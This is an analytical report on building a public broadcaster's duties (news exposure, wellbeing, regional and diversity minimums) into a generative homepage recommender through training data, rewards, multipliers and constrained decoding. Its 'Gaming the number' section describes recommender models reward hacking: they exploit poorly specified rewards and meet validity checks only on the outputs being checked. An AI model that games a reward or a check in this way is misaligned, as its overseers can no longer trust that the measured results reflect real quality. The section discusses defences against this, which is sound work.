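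| Five new rankings, taken together, with ordinary feeds (three platforms, 2024–25) | No clear change on the WHO-5; reported experiences worse by 0.04 SD | Polarisation down 0.03 SD | Minutes a day: Facebook down 0.37, Reddit down 0.20, X up 0.32 |

The evidence that ranking affects mood is fairly good for the moment of reading and weak for anything longer. Piccardi and colleagues found that people who saw fewer hostile posts were less angry and sad while scrolling, but not measurably so when asked after the experiment how social media had made them feel. Stray and colleagues changed people's feeds for months and found no effect on wellbeing. They could have missed a small one, since only 3,739 people answered the final survey and the extension that changed the feeds did not work on phones, where most social media use happens.

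The effects on attitudes are small and uncertain. In the X trial, the 95% confidence interval for the gain in warmth runs from 0.15 to 4.06 points. In the larger trial, polarisation was one of ten primary outcomes, so one result below the usual 5% threshold is less convincing than it would be if polarisation were the only one. But both trials found effects in the same direction, and Stray and colleagues estimate that theirs reversed about two and a half years of the average rise in American polarisation.

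The ranking that added news, which made up as much as 15% of the feed, is the closest to what a public broadcaster might do. Polarisation fell by 0.044 SD, the largest drop of the five, but people reported worse experiences, by 0.068 SD, and did not score measurably better on questions about the news. If the same happened on a broadcaster's page, a survey of viewers' experiences would count against showing the news that the remit requires. A broadcaster should not let one satisfaction score override its other duties.

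### From social feeds to a closed catalogue

None of these experiments involved a generated page, or even a streaming homepage, and some of their findings probably won't carry over. The political posts were harmful mostly because of hostility from other users, which a closed catalogue does not contain. A broadcaster's political programmes can still upset people, but some distressing reports belong on the page. RTBF's duty not to draw users towards content that arouses strong emotions comes closest to what the trials tested, but moving every upsetting programme down the page would also make the news harder to find.

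Social feeds and television also differ in how many choices a person makes. A post takes seconds to read, and a person in the X trial saw an average of 158 a day, so a ranking has many chances to influence them. A television viewer may make one choice in an evening and spend six hours on it. In that case, the larger risk to wellbeing comes from what happens after the first choice. A homepage has less influence at that stage, except through rows such as Continue Watching. *The Value of Personalized Recommendations* (2025), a study of Netflix, does not count that row as a recommendation and leaves it out of its interventions. Research designed this way can show little about whether a page helps people stop watching, though it can show how well the page helps them find something to watch.

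Human rating is easier with a closed catalogue because there are far fewer items. According to the same study, Netflix had about 7,000 titles in the United States in October 2025, whereas participants in Stray and colleagues' trial saw 196 million items. At ten minutes a title, one editor could rate all 7,000 in about seven months. A broadcaster could therefore use human ratings for qualities that software measures badly.

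The sleep-reminder result probably also applies to recommenders that compose whole pages, because it depends on how recommenders learn, not on who made the videos. Any system that trains on responses to its own pages could use the responses to a wellbeing message to learn what keeps people watching.

The main gap is that there seems to be no published trial that measures viewers' wellbeing on a generated homepage. *Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption* (2026) reports experimental evidence from Netflix on what people watch. The reported results of GenPage's live test cover engagement and the speed of the service. For news, *Re-Ranking News Comments by Constructiveness and Curiosity Significantly Increases Perceived Respect, Trustworthiness, and Interest* (2024) found benefits from putting better comments first, but it studied the discussion below an article, not which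 articles to show.

### Who decides what is good for a viewer

A wellbeing duty is more open to the charge of paternalism than a diversity duty. A broadcaster that offers a documentary is deciding what to put on its own page, but one that concludes from someone's late-night viewing that they need protection is judging how they live. That judgement may also be wrong, since someone watching at three in the morning may be a nurse who has just come home from work.

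Researchers in this field share some of the worry. Chenyan Jia, who worked on the X trial, told Northeastern University that the team reordered posts rather than removing any because "there might be censorship concerns". A broadcaster could likewise keep every programme easy to find, however it orders them.

The best reply to the complaint is that the broadcaster can ask viewers what they want instead of deciding alone. Anwar, Dhillon and Schoenebeck (2024), in *Recommendation and Temptation*, question the usual assumption that each user has a single measure of how much they benefit from an option. The same person can want an early night and then, at three in the morning, want a seventh episode. A system that learns only from plays detects only the wish for another episode. Asking viewers in the afternoon how they would like their evenings to go would give some weight to the wish for an early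 night. A viewer could, for example, choose a setting that stops new series appearing at the top of the page after eleven, and switch it off on holiday.

This reply works well for wellbeing, because the person who answers is also the person affected, but less well for duties that exist partly for other people's sake. If most viewers asked for a page without their political opponents, a public broadcaster would still owe the country a broad debate.

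Viewer control also leaves out those who never open the settings. Milli and colleagues note that real platforms rarely observe stated preferences, whether from surveys or from buttons such as "Do not recommend". Most viewers would therefore get whatever default the broadcaster chose. A mild default would give no extra reward for episodes after the third in a row. Training would then favour long sessions less, but viewers could still watch as many episodes as they liked.

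## Putting the obligations into training

GenPage's network first learns to imitate old pages and then learns to produce pages that earn higher reward. A broadcaster can build an obligation into either stage, but in the first stage the network also learns the decisions of whatever system made the old pages.

### What the old pages teach

The skew comes from the previous recommender, which chose the items that the new model learns from. For example, *OneRec Technical Report* (2025) explains that pretraining fits Kuaishou's OneRec, which generates one video at a time, to the videos that the previous recommender showed users. Similarly, if a broadcaster's old system never put a documentary at the top of a page, a new generator has no such page to learn from.

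Keeping only the successful pages can make the skew worse. Suppose the old service put a documentary row second on 10% of its pages, and 40% of those pages did well enough to become training examples, compared with 60% of the others. Documentary rows would then come second on only 7% of the training pages. *A Survey on Generative Recommendation* (2025) adds that this kind of training tends to overfit popular items, which reduces diversity further.

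Models that write each item as a code of several tokens have an extra problem, because they can underrate a niche item at every step of its code. If a model gives the correct token 80% of the probability it should at each of three steps, the item ends up with only 51% of the probability it should have. *Echoes in Filter Bubble* (2026) analyses this compounding mathematically. *Bringing Reasoning to Generative Recommendation Through the Lens of Cascaded Ranking* (2026) reports an average amplification of 246% for the most popular group of tokens. GenPage uses one token per item, so it avoids the compounding but not the skew in the data.

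Once the generator runs the service, it also learns from how users respond to its own pages. Yang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Do Generative Recommenders Deepen the Information Cocoon?*, simulated 15 rounds of this feedback. In each round, a recommender offered every simulated shopper five products, a language model playing the shopper picked one, and the recommender retrained on the choices. The range of categories narrowed in almost every case, though generally more slowly with the two generative recommenders than with the two conventional ones.

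The generative models did not always do better. Yang and colleagues also measured how far different shoppers' lists overlapped, on a scale from 0 (no shared products) to 1 (identical lists). For office products, the final overlap was 0.06 and 0.11 with the generative models and 0.14 and 0.22 with the conventional ones. For toys, one generative model finished at 0.057, above both conventional models. The shoppers were simulated and the recommenders were trained by imitation alone, so the result is only weak evidence about a page generator with a reward stage, but it suggests that a broadcaster should not rely on the generative design to keep its pages varied.

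The simplest correction is to weight some pages more heavily in pretraining. Counting each page with a documentary row in second place 4.5 times would raise their share of the example data from 7% to 25%. But those pages succeeded mostly with people who like documentaries, so the network might just learn to serve documentaries to them with more confidence. The service also needs pages that show how comedy fans respond to a documentary row, and the surest way to get them is to move the row up at random for a small share of visits. Keeping some editor-designed pages in every later round would also stop the model from training only on its own output.

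Another approach is to change what the model imitates. *Diverse-Teacher On-Policy Distillation for Generative Recommendation* (2026) trains one recommender to learn from several different teacher models. In a 15-day live test on a single module of the homepage of 1688, a Chinese wholesale site, it raised both the exposure of rarely shown items and the clicks per showing, compared with the site's existing generative recommender. Sellers of those items benefited even though the training included no term that a regulator would recognise as a fairness term.

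### Labels for public value

A reward can count public-interest programmes only if somebody has labelled them. At Swedish Radio, journalists mark whether their own stories serve particular public service goals. The Dutch broadcaster NPO uses its daily audience ratings as a weight in its recommender. *Civic Ground Truth in News Recommenders* (Meese and Herbertson, 2025) describes both practices and proposes a third source, a nationally representative survey about what news matters to society.

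NPO's ratings come from people who have watched a programme, and the people who chose a programme may not judge it as the country would. Meese and Herbertson, who work at RMIT University in Australia, want ratings from a cross-section of the public instead, and for a sample drawn from everything published. Their method has four steps:

1. Collect every article that the commercial site News.com.au publishes in a month, with its headline, picture, author and date.
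2. Compute features of each headline. Prominence is how often people look up the names in it on Wikipedia, sentiment is how emotional the wording is, and surprise is how unusual its combinations of words are. Other features detect clickbait.
3. Group the articles by these features and draw a sample from every group. Survey respondents rate the sampled articles for personal interest, for public interest and for several components of public value.
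4. Train a model to predict the ratings from the features, and use it to score articles that nobody has rated.

The last step is weak because the features mostly describe how a headline attracts attention. A dull headline about dam inspections may have the same prominence, sentiment and surprise as one about a golf tournament, and a model with only these features would then have to give both the same score. A broadcaster could do better by using synopses and transcripts, which GenPage already uses to represent new programmes, or could avoid extrapolating by having people rate its whole closed catalogue.

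The survey had not taken place when the paper came out, so there are no results on whether the predictions work. Meese and Herbertson expect some respondents to call a story important to society and still not want to read it, and they leave open what to recommend to them. Respondents may also give answers that make them look like good citizens. That bias does less harm to a public-interest label than to a measure of taste, because the survey asks what people think society needs.

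Because the survey measures each respondent's civic outlook, a broadcaster could compare different groups' answers and see that one part of the public values a programme highly even if the average is low. A single averaged score would hide the minority interests that many remits protect. Labels by programme makers may instead be inflated, because a journalist who knows that a tag brings more readers has a reason to apply it generously.

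### Valuing one token at a time

GenPage is trained on item rewards, which can be negative, as when a viewer sees a title and abandons it. Netflix tunes these rewards through live tests so that they track long-term satisfaction. Wang and colleagues describe two ways to train on these rewards, and only the first has run on the live service.

That method, weighted binary classification, teaches the network to estimate the value of each token separately. Every row or item that a viewer saw becomes a small yes-or-no question: given this viewer and everything earlier on the page, was this token a success? The sign of the reward supplies the answer and its size supplies the weight. A row's reward combines the rewards of the items in it. The loss that training tries to reduce is

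loss = −w · [ y · log σ(z) + (1 − y) · log(1 − σ(z)) ]

where z is the network's score for the token, σ(z) converts that score to a number between 0 and 1, y is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, and w is the weight.

Suppose *Roman Roads* has appeared ten times in similar situations. Three viewers watched it, for a reward of 2 each, and seven ignored it, for a reward of −0.5 each. The weighted successes total 6 and the weighted failures 3.5, so σ(z) settles near 6/9.5, or 63%. A hit crime series with the same rates over 1,000 showings also settles near 63%.

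Training then adds random negatives. For every row and item that a viewer saw, it draws some random tokens from the vocabulary and treats them as failures too. If it draws each of the two programmes four times, at a weight of 0.5, the documentary's value falls to 6/11.5, or 52%. The crime series' value barely changes, because the draws add only two points of failure to its 950 points of evidence. When GenPage builds a page, it takes the token with the highest value at each step, so it always chooses the series over the documentary, even though viewers who saw the two programmes liked them equally.

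This is the mild preference for popularity mentioned earlier, and Netflix has a sensible reason for it, because three plays in ten showings may be luck. But a programme with few showings gets a low value and so continues to be shown rarely, which is a problem if the broadcaster has a duty to give it exposure. The broadcaster could draw fewer random negatives from programmes it has a duty to promote, or set aside some showings to gather evidence about them.

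A broadcaster may be able to build its obligations into training without losing much engagement. Netflix's live test included five versions of GenPage, which differed in how many random negatives they were trained on and which past pages they learned from, and all five raised engagement by similar amounts. Wang and colleagues don't report how the number of random negatives affected niche titles, which a broadcaster would want to know.

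An exposure duty fits this method fairly well, since exposure adds up item by item. The broadcaster can give each public-interest item a bonus in proportion to the attention its position on the page receives. But the bonus can make a failed recommendation register as a success. If an ignored documentary has a reward of −0.5 and gets a bonus of 0.8, its total is 0.3, and the network learns to treat it as a small success. The network's score then combines viewers' preferences with the broadcaster's obligations to them, and an engineer can't determine either from the score.

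Duties about balance are harder to divide among tokens because the value of, say, a third programme on farming policy depends on which side the first two favoured. Training could give a bonus to the first programme on a page from each part of the remit but not to the second. The network could learn this because its scores depend on what is already on the page.

### Rewarding the whole page

Reinforcement learning, Netflix's other method, judges complete pages. It needs a second model, because most of the pages that the generator tries out during training never reach a viewer and so have no observed reward. This reward model learns from past pages to predict the total reward that a given page would earn. Training then repeats a loop:

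1. The generator, which starts from the pretrained network, composes several pages for the same viewer and moment.
2. The reward model predicts what each page would earn.
3. Simple rules add or subtract points. A page should look like a list of rows, for example, and rows that matter to the business should not sit too low.
4. Training makes the choices behind the better pages in the group more likely and those behind the worse pages less likely.

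A penalty restrains the whole process. It grows as the generator's choices drift from those of the pretrained network, so training in effect raises

average page reward − β · KL(generator, pretrained network)

where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, here applied to the probabilities of whole pages instead of to a mix of categories, and β sets how much drift costs. The reward model has learned mostly from pages like those Netflix already shows, and the penalty keeps the generator where its predictions are most reliable.

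The rule about business-critical rows has the same form as an exposure duty, and a broadcaster could apply it to its news or documentary row. Because the rule is a reward, it makes compliance more likely but doesn't guarantee it.

Wang and colleagues regard page-level training as the way to realise GenPage's full potential, but it is harder to carry out. They see promise in methods between token-level and page-level training. For a broadcaster, one such method might estimate engagement token by token and use a page-level term only for the duty. Software can compute that term exactly from the labels, so no model is needed to predict it.

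### A minimum and its price

A fixed bonus for documentaries is a price, whereas most duties are minimums. To encode a minimum directly, a broadcaster can write it as a constraint:

maximise average engagement, subject to average exposure ≥ c

where c is the minimum share of attention for public-interest programmes. The usual way to train on such a problem is to give each page the score

score = engagement + λ · exposure

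and to adjust λ, called the multiplier, according to how far the service is from the minimum:

new λ = max(0, λ + η · (c − current exposure))

The multiplier rises while the duty is unmet and falls once the service exceeds the minimum. The step size η sets how fast it moves. *Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment* (2026) describes this procedure for the kind of reinforcement learning GenPage uses, with a separate multiplier for each target.

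On the four-row page, a public-interest row gets 6.7% of the attention in fourth place and 26.7% in second. If the page earns 10 units of engagement with the row in fourth place and 9.4 with it in second, then it scores higher with the row in fourth place when the multiplier λ is zero. Moving the row to second place reduces engagement by 0.6 units and increases exposure by 0.2, so the page scores higher with the row in second place once λ exceeds 0.6/0.2, or 3.

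If the minimum is 15% and η is 10, each round with the row in fourth place leaves a gap of 8.3 percentage points and adds 0.83 to the multiplier. After four rounds it reaches 3.3 and the row moves up. Exposure now exceeds the minimum, the multiplier drops back below 3, and the row moves down again. Over many rounds, the row spends about 42% of them in second place, which is the share that brings average exposure to 15%:

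0.42 × 26.7% + 0.58 × 6.7% ≈ 15%

In practice, engineers would use smaller steps and a generator that varies its choices, so that about 42% of visits get the second layout at any given time.

The multiplier also shows management how much engagement the duty gives up. At a value of 3, ten percentage points of attention reduce engagement by 0.3 units, or 3% of the page's total. The board can set the minimum, which it is able to discuss, and the engineers can report the lost engagement. With a fixed weight, the engineers choose the weight and the share of attention depends on it. Suppose they set it at 4, and a new hit drama then raised the engagement lost by putting the row second from 0.6 to 0.9 units. Second place would now need a weight above 4.5, so the row would slip back to fourth without anyone deciding to move it.

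The weakness of this constraint is that it covers only average exposure. Suppose a page with no public-interest row earns 10.2. At a multiplier of 3, it scores the same as the other two layouts. The service could then put the row second on 56% of visits and leave it out of the rest. Average exposure would still be 15% and average engagement would still be 9.75, so the formula would rate the two solutions equally, although one of them gives some people no public-interest row.

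Personalisation makes an uneven result more likely, because the way to meet an average duty with the least loss is to serve the people who need it least. Suppose that moving the row up loses 0.2 units for the half of viewers who like documentaries and 1.0 for the other half. The multiplier then stops at 1, where the documentary fans get the row in second place on 83% of visits and the others never do. Training will settle on this result because it meets the 15% minimum with a third of the loss from treating everyone alike.

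The solution is to set a separate minimum, with its own multiplier, for each person or at least each large group. *Equity by Design?* (2026) does something similar for producers. Each has a minimum exposure, and only shortfalls add to the penalty, so extra exposure for one producer can't offset another's shortfall. Maintaining separate multipliers for millions of viewers would be unwieldy. *Generative Optimization for Incentivized Advertising with Global Level Constraints* (2026) suggests a way around this by training one model across the whole range of multiplier values and supplying the current value as an input, so that changing a threshold needs no retraining. A broadcaster could feed in a higher value for a viewer who has fallen behind the monthly minimum. This extrapolates from advertising, and nobody seems to have tried it on a homepage.

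### The pull of the old pages

Netflix's penalty for drifting from the pretrained network works against a duty that the old service neglected. For a choice between two layouts, the penalised optimum has the same form as the update rule of Qiu and colleagues:

new odds = old odds × exp(difference in score / β)

Suppose the pretrained network puts the row second on 1% of visits, and β is 0.1. At a multiplier of 4, putting the row second scores 0.2 more than putting it fourth, but the trained generator would still put it second on only 7% of visits. Reaching the 42% that the duty requires would take a multiplier of about 5.1. If the pretrained network had put the row in second place on half of visits, a multiplier of 2.8 would have been enough.

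Data and reward should therefore be used together. Rebalancing the old pages first makes the duty easier to enforce later. It also gives the reward model better evidence about pages with the row in second place. The model has seen few of these, so its estimate of 9.4 may be badly wrong. *Reward Guided Decoding for Generative Recommendation* (2026) points out that a penalty on drift is the multiplier form of a limit on drift, so a broadcaster would be enforcing a duty that requires it to depart from the old service while also limiting how far it can depart.

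### Constraints and quotas in practice

Kuaishou probably has the closest thing to a public-interest constraint in a deployed generative recommender. When OneRec replaced the older system, the share of recommendations going to "viral content farms", which repost and clip other people's videos, rose significantly unless engineers filtered the output afterwards. The engineers then set an acceptable share and, whenever these videos exceeded it, multiplied their reward in training by a factor below 1. The videos' exposure fell by 9.59%, while watch time and time in the app stayed stable.

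This was a limit on bad content in a feed that generates single videos, and a minimum for good content on a page may involve a larger trade-off. The formula would also need care at Netflix, where rewards can be negative. Halving an ignored item's reward of −0.5 raises it to −0.25, which would make the unwanted item look better.

Kuaishou has also tried quotas. *Multi-Decoder OneRec* (2026) adds separate generating components to one shared model, including one for new videos, and gives each a fixed share of the candidates. In a week-long test in Brazil, the measure for new videos rose by 2.09% and usage time by 0.37%. Ranking stages still followed the generator, so the quota controlled the mix of candidates but not what people saw.

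An adjustable multiplier outperformed a fixed weight in a test at Spotify. In *Stochastic Primal-Dual Decoding for Multiobjective Generative Recommender Systems*, Moor, Kretschman and colleagues (2026) compared the two on about a million users' playlists, with a target share of listening for a designated set of tracks. The multiplier raised that share by 5.44%, without reducing the minutes played, and the fixed weight raised it by 3.60%. Their system adjusts the multiplier while generating each playlist, without changing the trained model. They prefer this because an obligation stored in a model's parameters is slow and costly to update when targets or labels change.

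That objection has some force for a broadcaster whose priorities shift during an election campaign. It is weaker for a standing duty, particularly if the service updates its model every day, as Netflix does, and can update the multiplier at the same time.

A learned policy may also be unnecessary. *FARE* (Chinta, Tran and Katukuri, 2026), designed for use in financial services, gives each of up to ten content categories a target share of the top position. It compares two trained policies with a simple controller that boosts whichever category is behind its target, most strongly where the click predictions are least certain. The controller came closest to the targets when fairness was the only aim. One trained policy did better on synthetic data and the other on real data from a video app, so neither was reliable. Chinta and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of telling which single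 decision changed a long-run share. Every category appeared on every list, so the study did not test pages that have to leave out most of the catalogue.

### Diversity without a reward for it

The GenPage results give some hope that part of this work is unnecessary. Pages became substantially more diverse during reinforcement learning, even though the reward contained no term for diversity. Wang and colleagues interpret this as the generator improving the page as a whole, not just picking the best token at each step. This is plausible, because if viewers tire of a fourth comedy row, the reward model can learn that, and training will then steer the generator away from such pages.

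The increase, however, was in the average distance between the embeddings of the items on a page, which can be high even if the page has no news or culture. Three films about farming can also count as different even if they all take the farmers' side. The result therefore doesn't show whether the pages offered a range of viewpoints or covered the categories of a remit. It also doesn't show whether different viewers got different pages or all got the same varied one.

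The comparison was also with the pretrained network, not with Netflix's earlier homepage, and nobody saw the pages. Diversity rose because a model predicted higher rewards for varied pages. The token-by-token version produced the unplanned shifts in the live test between new and established titles, between films and series, and between titles with higher and lower "engagement quality". Netflix has not yet explained these shifts. A broadcaster could fairly expect page-level training to reduce repetition, but it would still have to explicitly reward the parts of its remit that viewers wouldn't miss.

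Other companies do put diversity into training, usually as a secondary goal to engagement. Tencent's *HiGR* adds a term for the average distance between the items it plans for a list, then trains on pairs of better and worse lists, judged on three criteria that include diversity. The system raised watch time by 1.22% in live tests, but the tests covered the whole system, so diversity's part in the gain is unknown. *OneReason Technical Report* (2026) describes a reward that counts diversity only when the recommendations also contain the item the user went on to choose. *Once Generated, Ranked* (2026) treats diversity as an auxiliary signal and adjusts it so that it does not interfere with the main, engagement-based reward.

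These designs make commercial sense, and they limit the damage from a badly chosen diversity measure. They suit a legal duty poorly, because they put engagement first when the two conflict. Academic work more often treats fairness as an aim in its own right. *Adaptive Autoguidance for Item-Side Fairness in Diffusion Recommender Systems* (Li, Escobedo and colleagues, 2026) added a term for balanced exposure across popular and unpopular items. On three public datasets, exposure became more even and accuracy fell slightly. The recommender doesn't generate a sequence, however, and a small loss of accuracy on old data may correspond to a larger or smaller loss of viewers.

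### Gaming the number

Reward hacking occurs when training produces outputs whose predicted reward is higher than their quality justifies. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) explains that the risk grows with more optimisation, because a reward model can be accurate on average and still score some kinds of output far too highly, and training will move towards those outputs. For recommenders, *OxygenREC-v2* (2026) attributes the problem to unfamiliar outputs, which models trained on old data score unreliably.

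In one comparison at Kuaishou, letting OneRec learn from its current outputs instead of the pretrained model's raised the predicted chance of viewing by 5.6%, but the gain in time spent in the app, measured on real users, rose only from 1.51% to 1.56%. Kuaishou's engineers attributed the gap to slight reward hacking caused by a poor definition of the reward.

These trials used only the predicted chance of viewing as the reward, to make the effect of training easy to see. In one trial, reinforcement learning nearly doubled the gain in watch time, from 1.62% to 3.17%, but the drop in the number of videos viewed grew from 4.18% to 9.87%. A broadcaster that rewarded only viewing time might also find that people watched longer but sampled less. At Kuaishou, a learned score that combined several kinds of response raised both watch time and the number of videos viewed.

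Rules can be gamed too. Reinforcement learning had caused more than half of OneRec's codes to match no existing video, so the engineers added a reward for valid codes. When they checked only the five most probable of 128 outputs, those five soon became 100% valid, while validity across all 128 rose and then fell. When they checked five at random, validity climbed steadily to 95%. This applies fairly directly to public-interest rules, since a reward that checks only the first six rows of a page gives the generator no incentive to follow the rule in the seventh.

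If a reward based on labels counts every documentary equally towards the minimum, training will favour those that reduce engagement least, which may well be the ones about murders. This legitimately satisfies a duty to show documentaries, but it is a poor way to satisfy a duty to educate. More powerful training only reaches the same result faster. *Exploration of Reinforcement Learning in Generative Recommendation Models* (2026) acknowledges that its improved training method does not solve the problem of specifying the reward.

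Several defences exist besides the penalty on drift. In *Adaptive Loss Balancing for Noise-Robust GRPO in Generative Recommendation*, Xu and Li (2026) found at the retailer JD.com that the reward helped mainly when the generator was uncertain and the reward model could distinguish the right item from the wrong ones. They switch the reward off in other cases, where it made little difference or did harm. For a broadcaster, this could mean ignoring predicted rewards for kinds of page that the old service rarely showed, until it has some real responses to them.

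Another defence is to keep one measure out of training. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025) describes comparing the reward that training optimises with the reward from a second model that is not used in training. A widening gap between the two is a sign of reward hacking. Similarly, *Improving Diversity in LLM Short Story Generation* (2026) rewards variety in genre, style, tone and names, but keeps the standard measures of diversity for evaluation because a model could learn to exploit them.

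GenPage has no such separation yet. Wang and colleagues say their page-level evaluation is largely circular because it relies on the reward model the generator trains against, and that outside raters can't easily replace it because they don't know what a particular viewer would enjoy. A broadcaster can more easily use human raters to check whether pages meet its duties, because an editor can see that a page has no news, or that all its documentaries are about murder, without knowing the viewer's tastes.

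## Enforcing rules while the page is generated

Training can make pages without news rare, but it cannot rule them out. For rules that every page must follow, Netflix uses constrained decoding, in which software blocks any token that would break a rule before the model chooses each token. Wang and colleagues give three examples from GenPage: no duplicates, certain rows in fixed positions, and only comedies in a comedy row.

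### One place at a time

Suppose the comedy fan has scrolled down to a third row, Comedies, and GenPage has to fill its first place. This takes four steps:

1. The software works out which tokens the rules permit here. The next token has to be an item, the item has to be a comedy, and it must not be on the page already.
2. The software sets the score of every other token to minus infinity, which makes the probability of choosing it zero. Engineers call this pattern of permitted and blocked tokens a mask.
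3. The model chooses among the tokens that remain. GenPage takes the one with the highest score.
4. The software adds that token to the page, updates its record of what the page contains and moves on to the next place.

With invented probabilities, the mask has this effect:

| Programme | Probability before | Permitted? | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Flatmates* | 40% | No, already on the page | 0% |
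| *Cold Harbour* | 25% | No, a thriller | 0% |
| *Late Shift* | 20% | Yes | 57% |
| *Office Party* | 10% | Yes | 29% |
| Other comedies | 5% | Yes | 14% |

The permitted programmes together had 35% of the probability, so dividing each programme's probability by 0.35 brings the total back to 100%. *Late Shift* moves from third most likely to most likely.

When each item is a single token, a rule such as "only comedies" is a list of permitted tokens. Rules are harder to enforce when each item takes several tokens. *LEGIT* (Fang, Liu and Saliba, 2026) describes a search engine that Uber Eats is building, which generates a whole page of stores, each with a row of menu items, and represents every store and item by a code of five tokens. The software has to check at each token whether the unfinished code can still lead to something permitted. Only about one in ten billion possible codes belongs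 to a real store or item. When Fang and colleagues switched off every check except the rules for the page's layout, the pages looked complete, but none of the stores on them existed.

Codes can also make a rule less precise. About ten of Uber's menu items share each code, and the mask permits a code if any of them qualifies. If a regional documentary shared a code with a national one, the software would need a further step to make sure the regional documentary appeared.

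A homepage needs a new mask for each request and position, unlike many other uses of language models, where one fixed set of constraints serves every request. What the homepage may show depends on the viewer, the time and the rest of the page. A children's profile excludes some programmes, licences expire, and a title shown in one row cannot appear in the rows below. Netflix had to modify the software that runs its model to build these masks quickly enough. *GRACE* (2026) deals with a similar problem in advertising, where the permitted items depend on the targeting rules in force at the time of the request.

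The delay from masking varies widely. A straightforward version of Uber's masks made each token take about five times as long as unrestricted generation, and the fastest of 36 versions cut this to about 1.7 times. *Vectorizing the Trie* (Su, Heldt and colleagues, 2026) reports that masking took 0.25% of the model's running time at YouTube, where a single list of permitted videos served everyone. The two systems also differ in other ways, but a rule that is the same for everyone is easier to prepare in advance. Masks do not have to make a homepage slow, since GenPage delivered pages 20% faster than the system it replaced.

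### Three public-interest rules

Pinning a news row is the simplest public-interest rule to write as a mask. When the model is about to start the second row, the software blocks every token except the one for News. Netflix pins rows the same way and gives a popular games row as its example. A category rule then limits the news row to news, and the model still selects which reports to show.

Limiting how many items one provider can have on a page requires a counter. If a page may show at most three programmes from the same production company, the software counts them as it adds them and blocks the company's remaining programmes after the third. Uber's page allows only one store per chain, so choosing one branch immediately blocks all the others.

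For a minimum number of regional programmes, the software also has to know how many places are left. It blocks all other programmes when

regional programmes so far + places left after this one < minimum

Suppose a row of six must contain at least two regional programmes. The first four places are unrestricted. If the model has chosen no regional programme in those four places, the sum at the fifth is 0 programmes chosen + 1 place left after it, which is less than 2, so only regional programmes are permitted there. The same happens at the sixth place.

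The rule works, but it leaves the required programmes until the last places, which get the least attention. A better version requires at least one regional programme in the first three places and two in the first six. *Fairness-Aware Ranking in Search & Recommendation Systems* (Geyik, Ambler and Kenthapadi, 2019) uses this approach for LinkedIn's searches for job candidates. It applies the target to lists of every length, so a group with a target of 30% must have at least three of the first ten places and six of the first twenty.

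*OneTrans-GSR* (2026), a paper from ByteDance, describes a model that assembles lists of products, videos, livestreams and adverts for online shoppers. A single rule can set both the minimum and the maximum number of items of one kind in any run of consecutive places of a given length. A broadcaster could use such a rule to require one or two regional programmes in any five consecutive places, which would keep them from disappearing or bunching together.

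### When nothing permitted is left

Several rules can each be satisfied at every step and still leave the last place impossible to fill. Take a row of three that must include at least one regional programme and may include only one programme from each provider. The candidates are:

| Programme | Provider | Regional? | Model's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Cold Harbour* | Northlight | No | 0.9 |
| *Quiz Night* | Redbrick | No | 0.8 |
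| *Late Shift* | Opal | No | 0.7 |
| *Valley Farms* | Northlight | Yes | 0.4 |

The model picks *Cold Harbour* for the first place. Both rules permit this because Northlight has not reached its cap and two places remain for a regional programme. The model then picks *Quiz Night* for the second place, which both rules also permit. The third place must now go to a regional programme, but the only one comes from Northlight, which has reached its cap, so no permitted programme is left.

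To avoid this, the software has to check before each choice that the rest of the row can still satisfy all the rules together. It would block *Cold Harbour* at the start, because choosing it makes *Valley Farms* unavailable. The row would then be *Quiz Night*, *Late Shift* and *Valley Farms*. Two rules that each looked mild would together exclude the programme with the highest score. A broadcaster should therefore test its rules together, on its actual catalogue, before it adopts them.

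ByteDance's system checks each rule separately, and *OneTrans-GSR* acknowledges that passing every check does not guarantee a valid list. LinkedIn's engineers found that the simplest method, which takes the highest-scoring candidate unless a group is about to fall short, "may easily fall into an infeasible state". They proposed a partial remedy that takes little computation. Suppose three groups have targets of 55%, 30% and 15%, and have five, three and one of the first nine places. No group is short at the tenth place, but the largest group will need a sixth member by the eleventh, while the smallest will not need a second until the fourteenth. The remedy gives the tenth place to the largest group, which makes it less likely that two groups will need the same place later.

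Complete lookahead can be much harder. *Ranking with Fairness Constraints* (Celis, Straszak and Vishnoi, 2017) shows that finding the best valid list is manageable when each item counts towards only one rule. When an item can count towards three or more, even deciding whether a valid list exists is NP-hard, so no known method is sure to stay fast as the problem grows. Television programmes often count towards several rules. A single film can be regional, educational, in a minority language and from a capped provider.

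That result describes the worst case, but a homepage has few places and usually many candidates. Celis and colleagues show that when all the rules are caps, a valid list exists if the caps still allow plenty of items for every place. The risk for a broadcaster comes mostly from minimums on scarce content, such as new children's programmes in a regional language.

Another approach is to score whole pages and keep the best. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Constraint-Aware Generative Re-ranking for Multi-Objective Optimization in Advertising Feeds*, do this at the Chinese video platform Bilibili, where a list may contain at most two adverts, a minimum distance apart. These rules allow so few lists that the software can build and score them all. Li and colleagues prove that checking every valid list finds the best one according to their model, but their procedure saves time by keeping only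 the best list with one advert before it tries adding another, so it could miss the best pair. A broadcaster could compare every valid page when placing a single news row that may go in any of the first four positions, since there would be only four pages to score.

Sometimes no page can satisfy every rule, perhaps because the licences for all the regional comedies have expired. Uber's software checks that a candidate remains before it adds a place to a row, and leaves the place out if there is none. That is sensible when there are too few restaurants, but shortening a row doesn't help a broadcaster meet a required minimum. The broadcaster needs to decide in advance which rule to relax, or the result will depend on a default chosen by a programmer.

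### Long rows and inherited lists

GenPage generates part of a long row one item at a time and fills the rest by ranking. Netflix applies the same rules to both parts. Rules about individual items work equally well in the ranked part, because the software can remove thrillers and duplicates before it fills the places.

When a rule counts items, the software has to check it again each time it fills a place. Suppose a row of ten may contain at most three Northlight programmes, and one of the first three items is from Northlight. The seven highest-scoring candidates for the remaining places include five more Northlight programmes. A mask computed once would permit all five, because any one of them alone would bring the total only to two. The software instead has to work down the ranking and skip Northlight's programmes once it has added two more.

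Programmes that meet a regional minimum for the whole row could also end up in its last few places, where they would get little attention. The easiest solution is to apply the minimum to the places that the model generates one at a time. Viewers notice those places most, and the model can then choose the following items to suit the regional programme.

GenPage's live test relied on the old system's lists of eligible rows and titles, so it shows that a page generator can work well within established filters. The test didn't measure how fast or reliable GenPage would be if its own masks had to enforce every rule.

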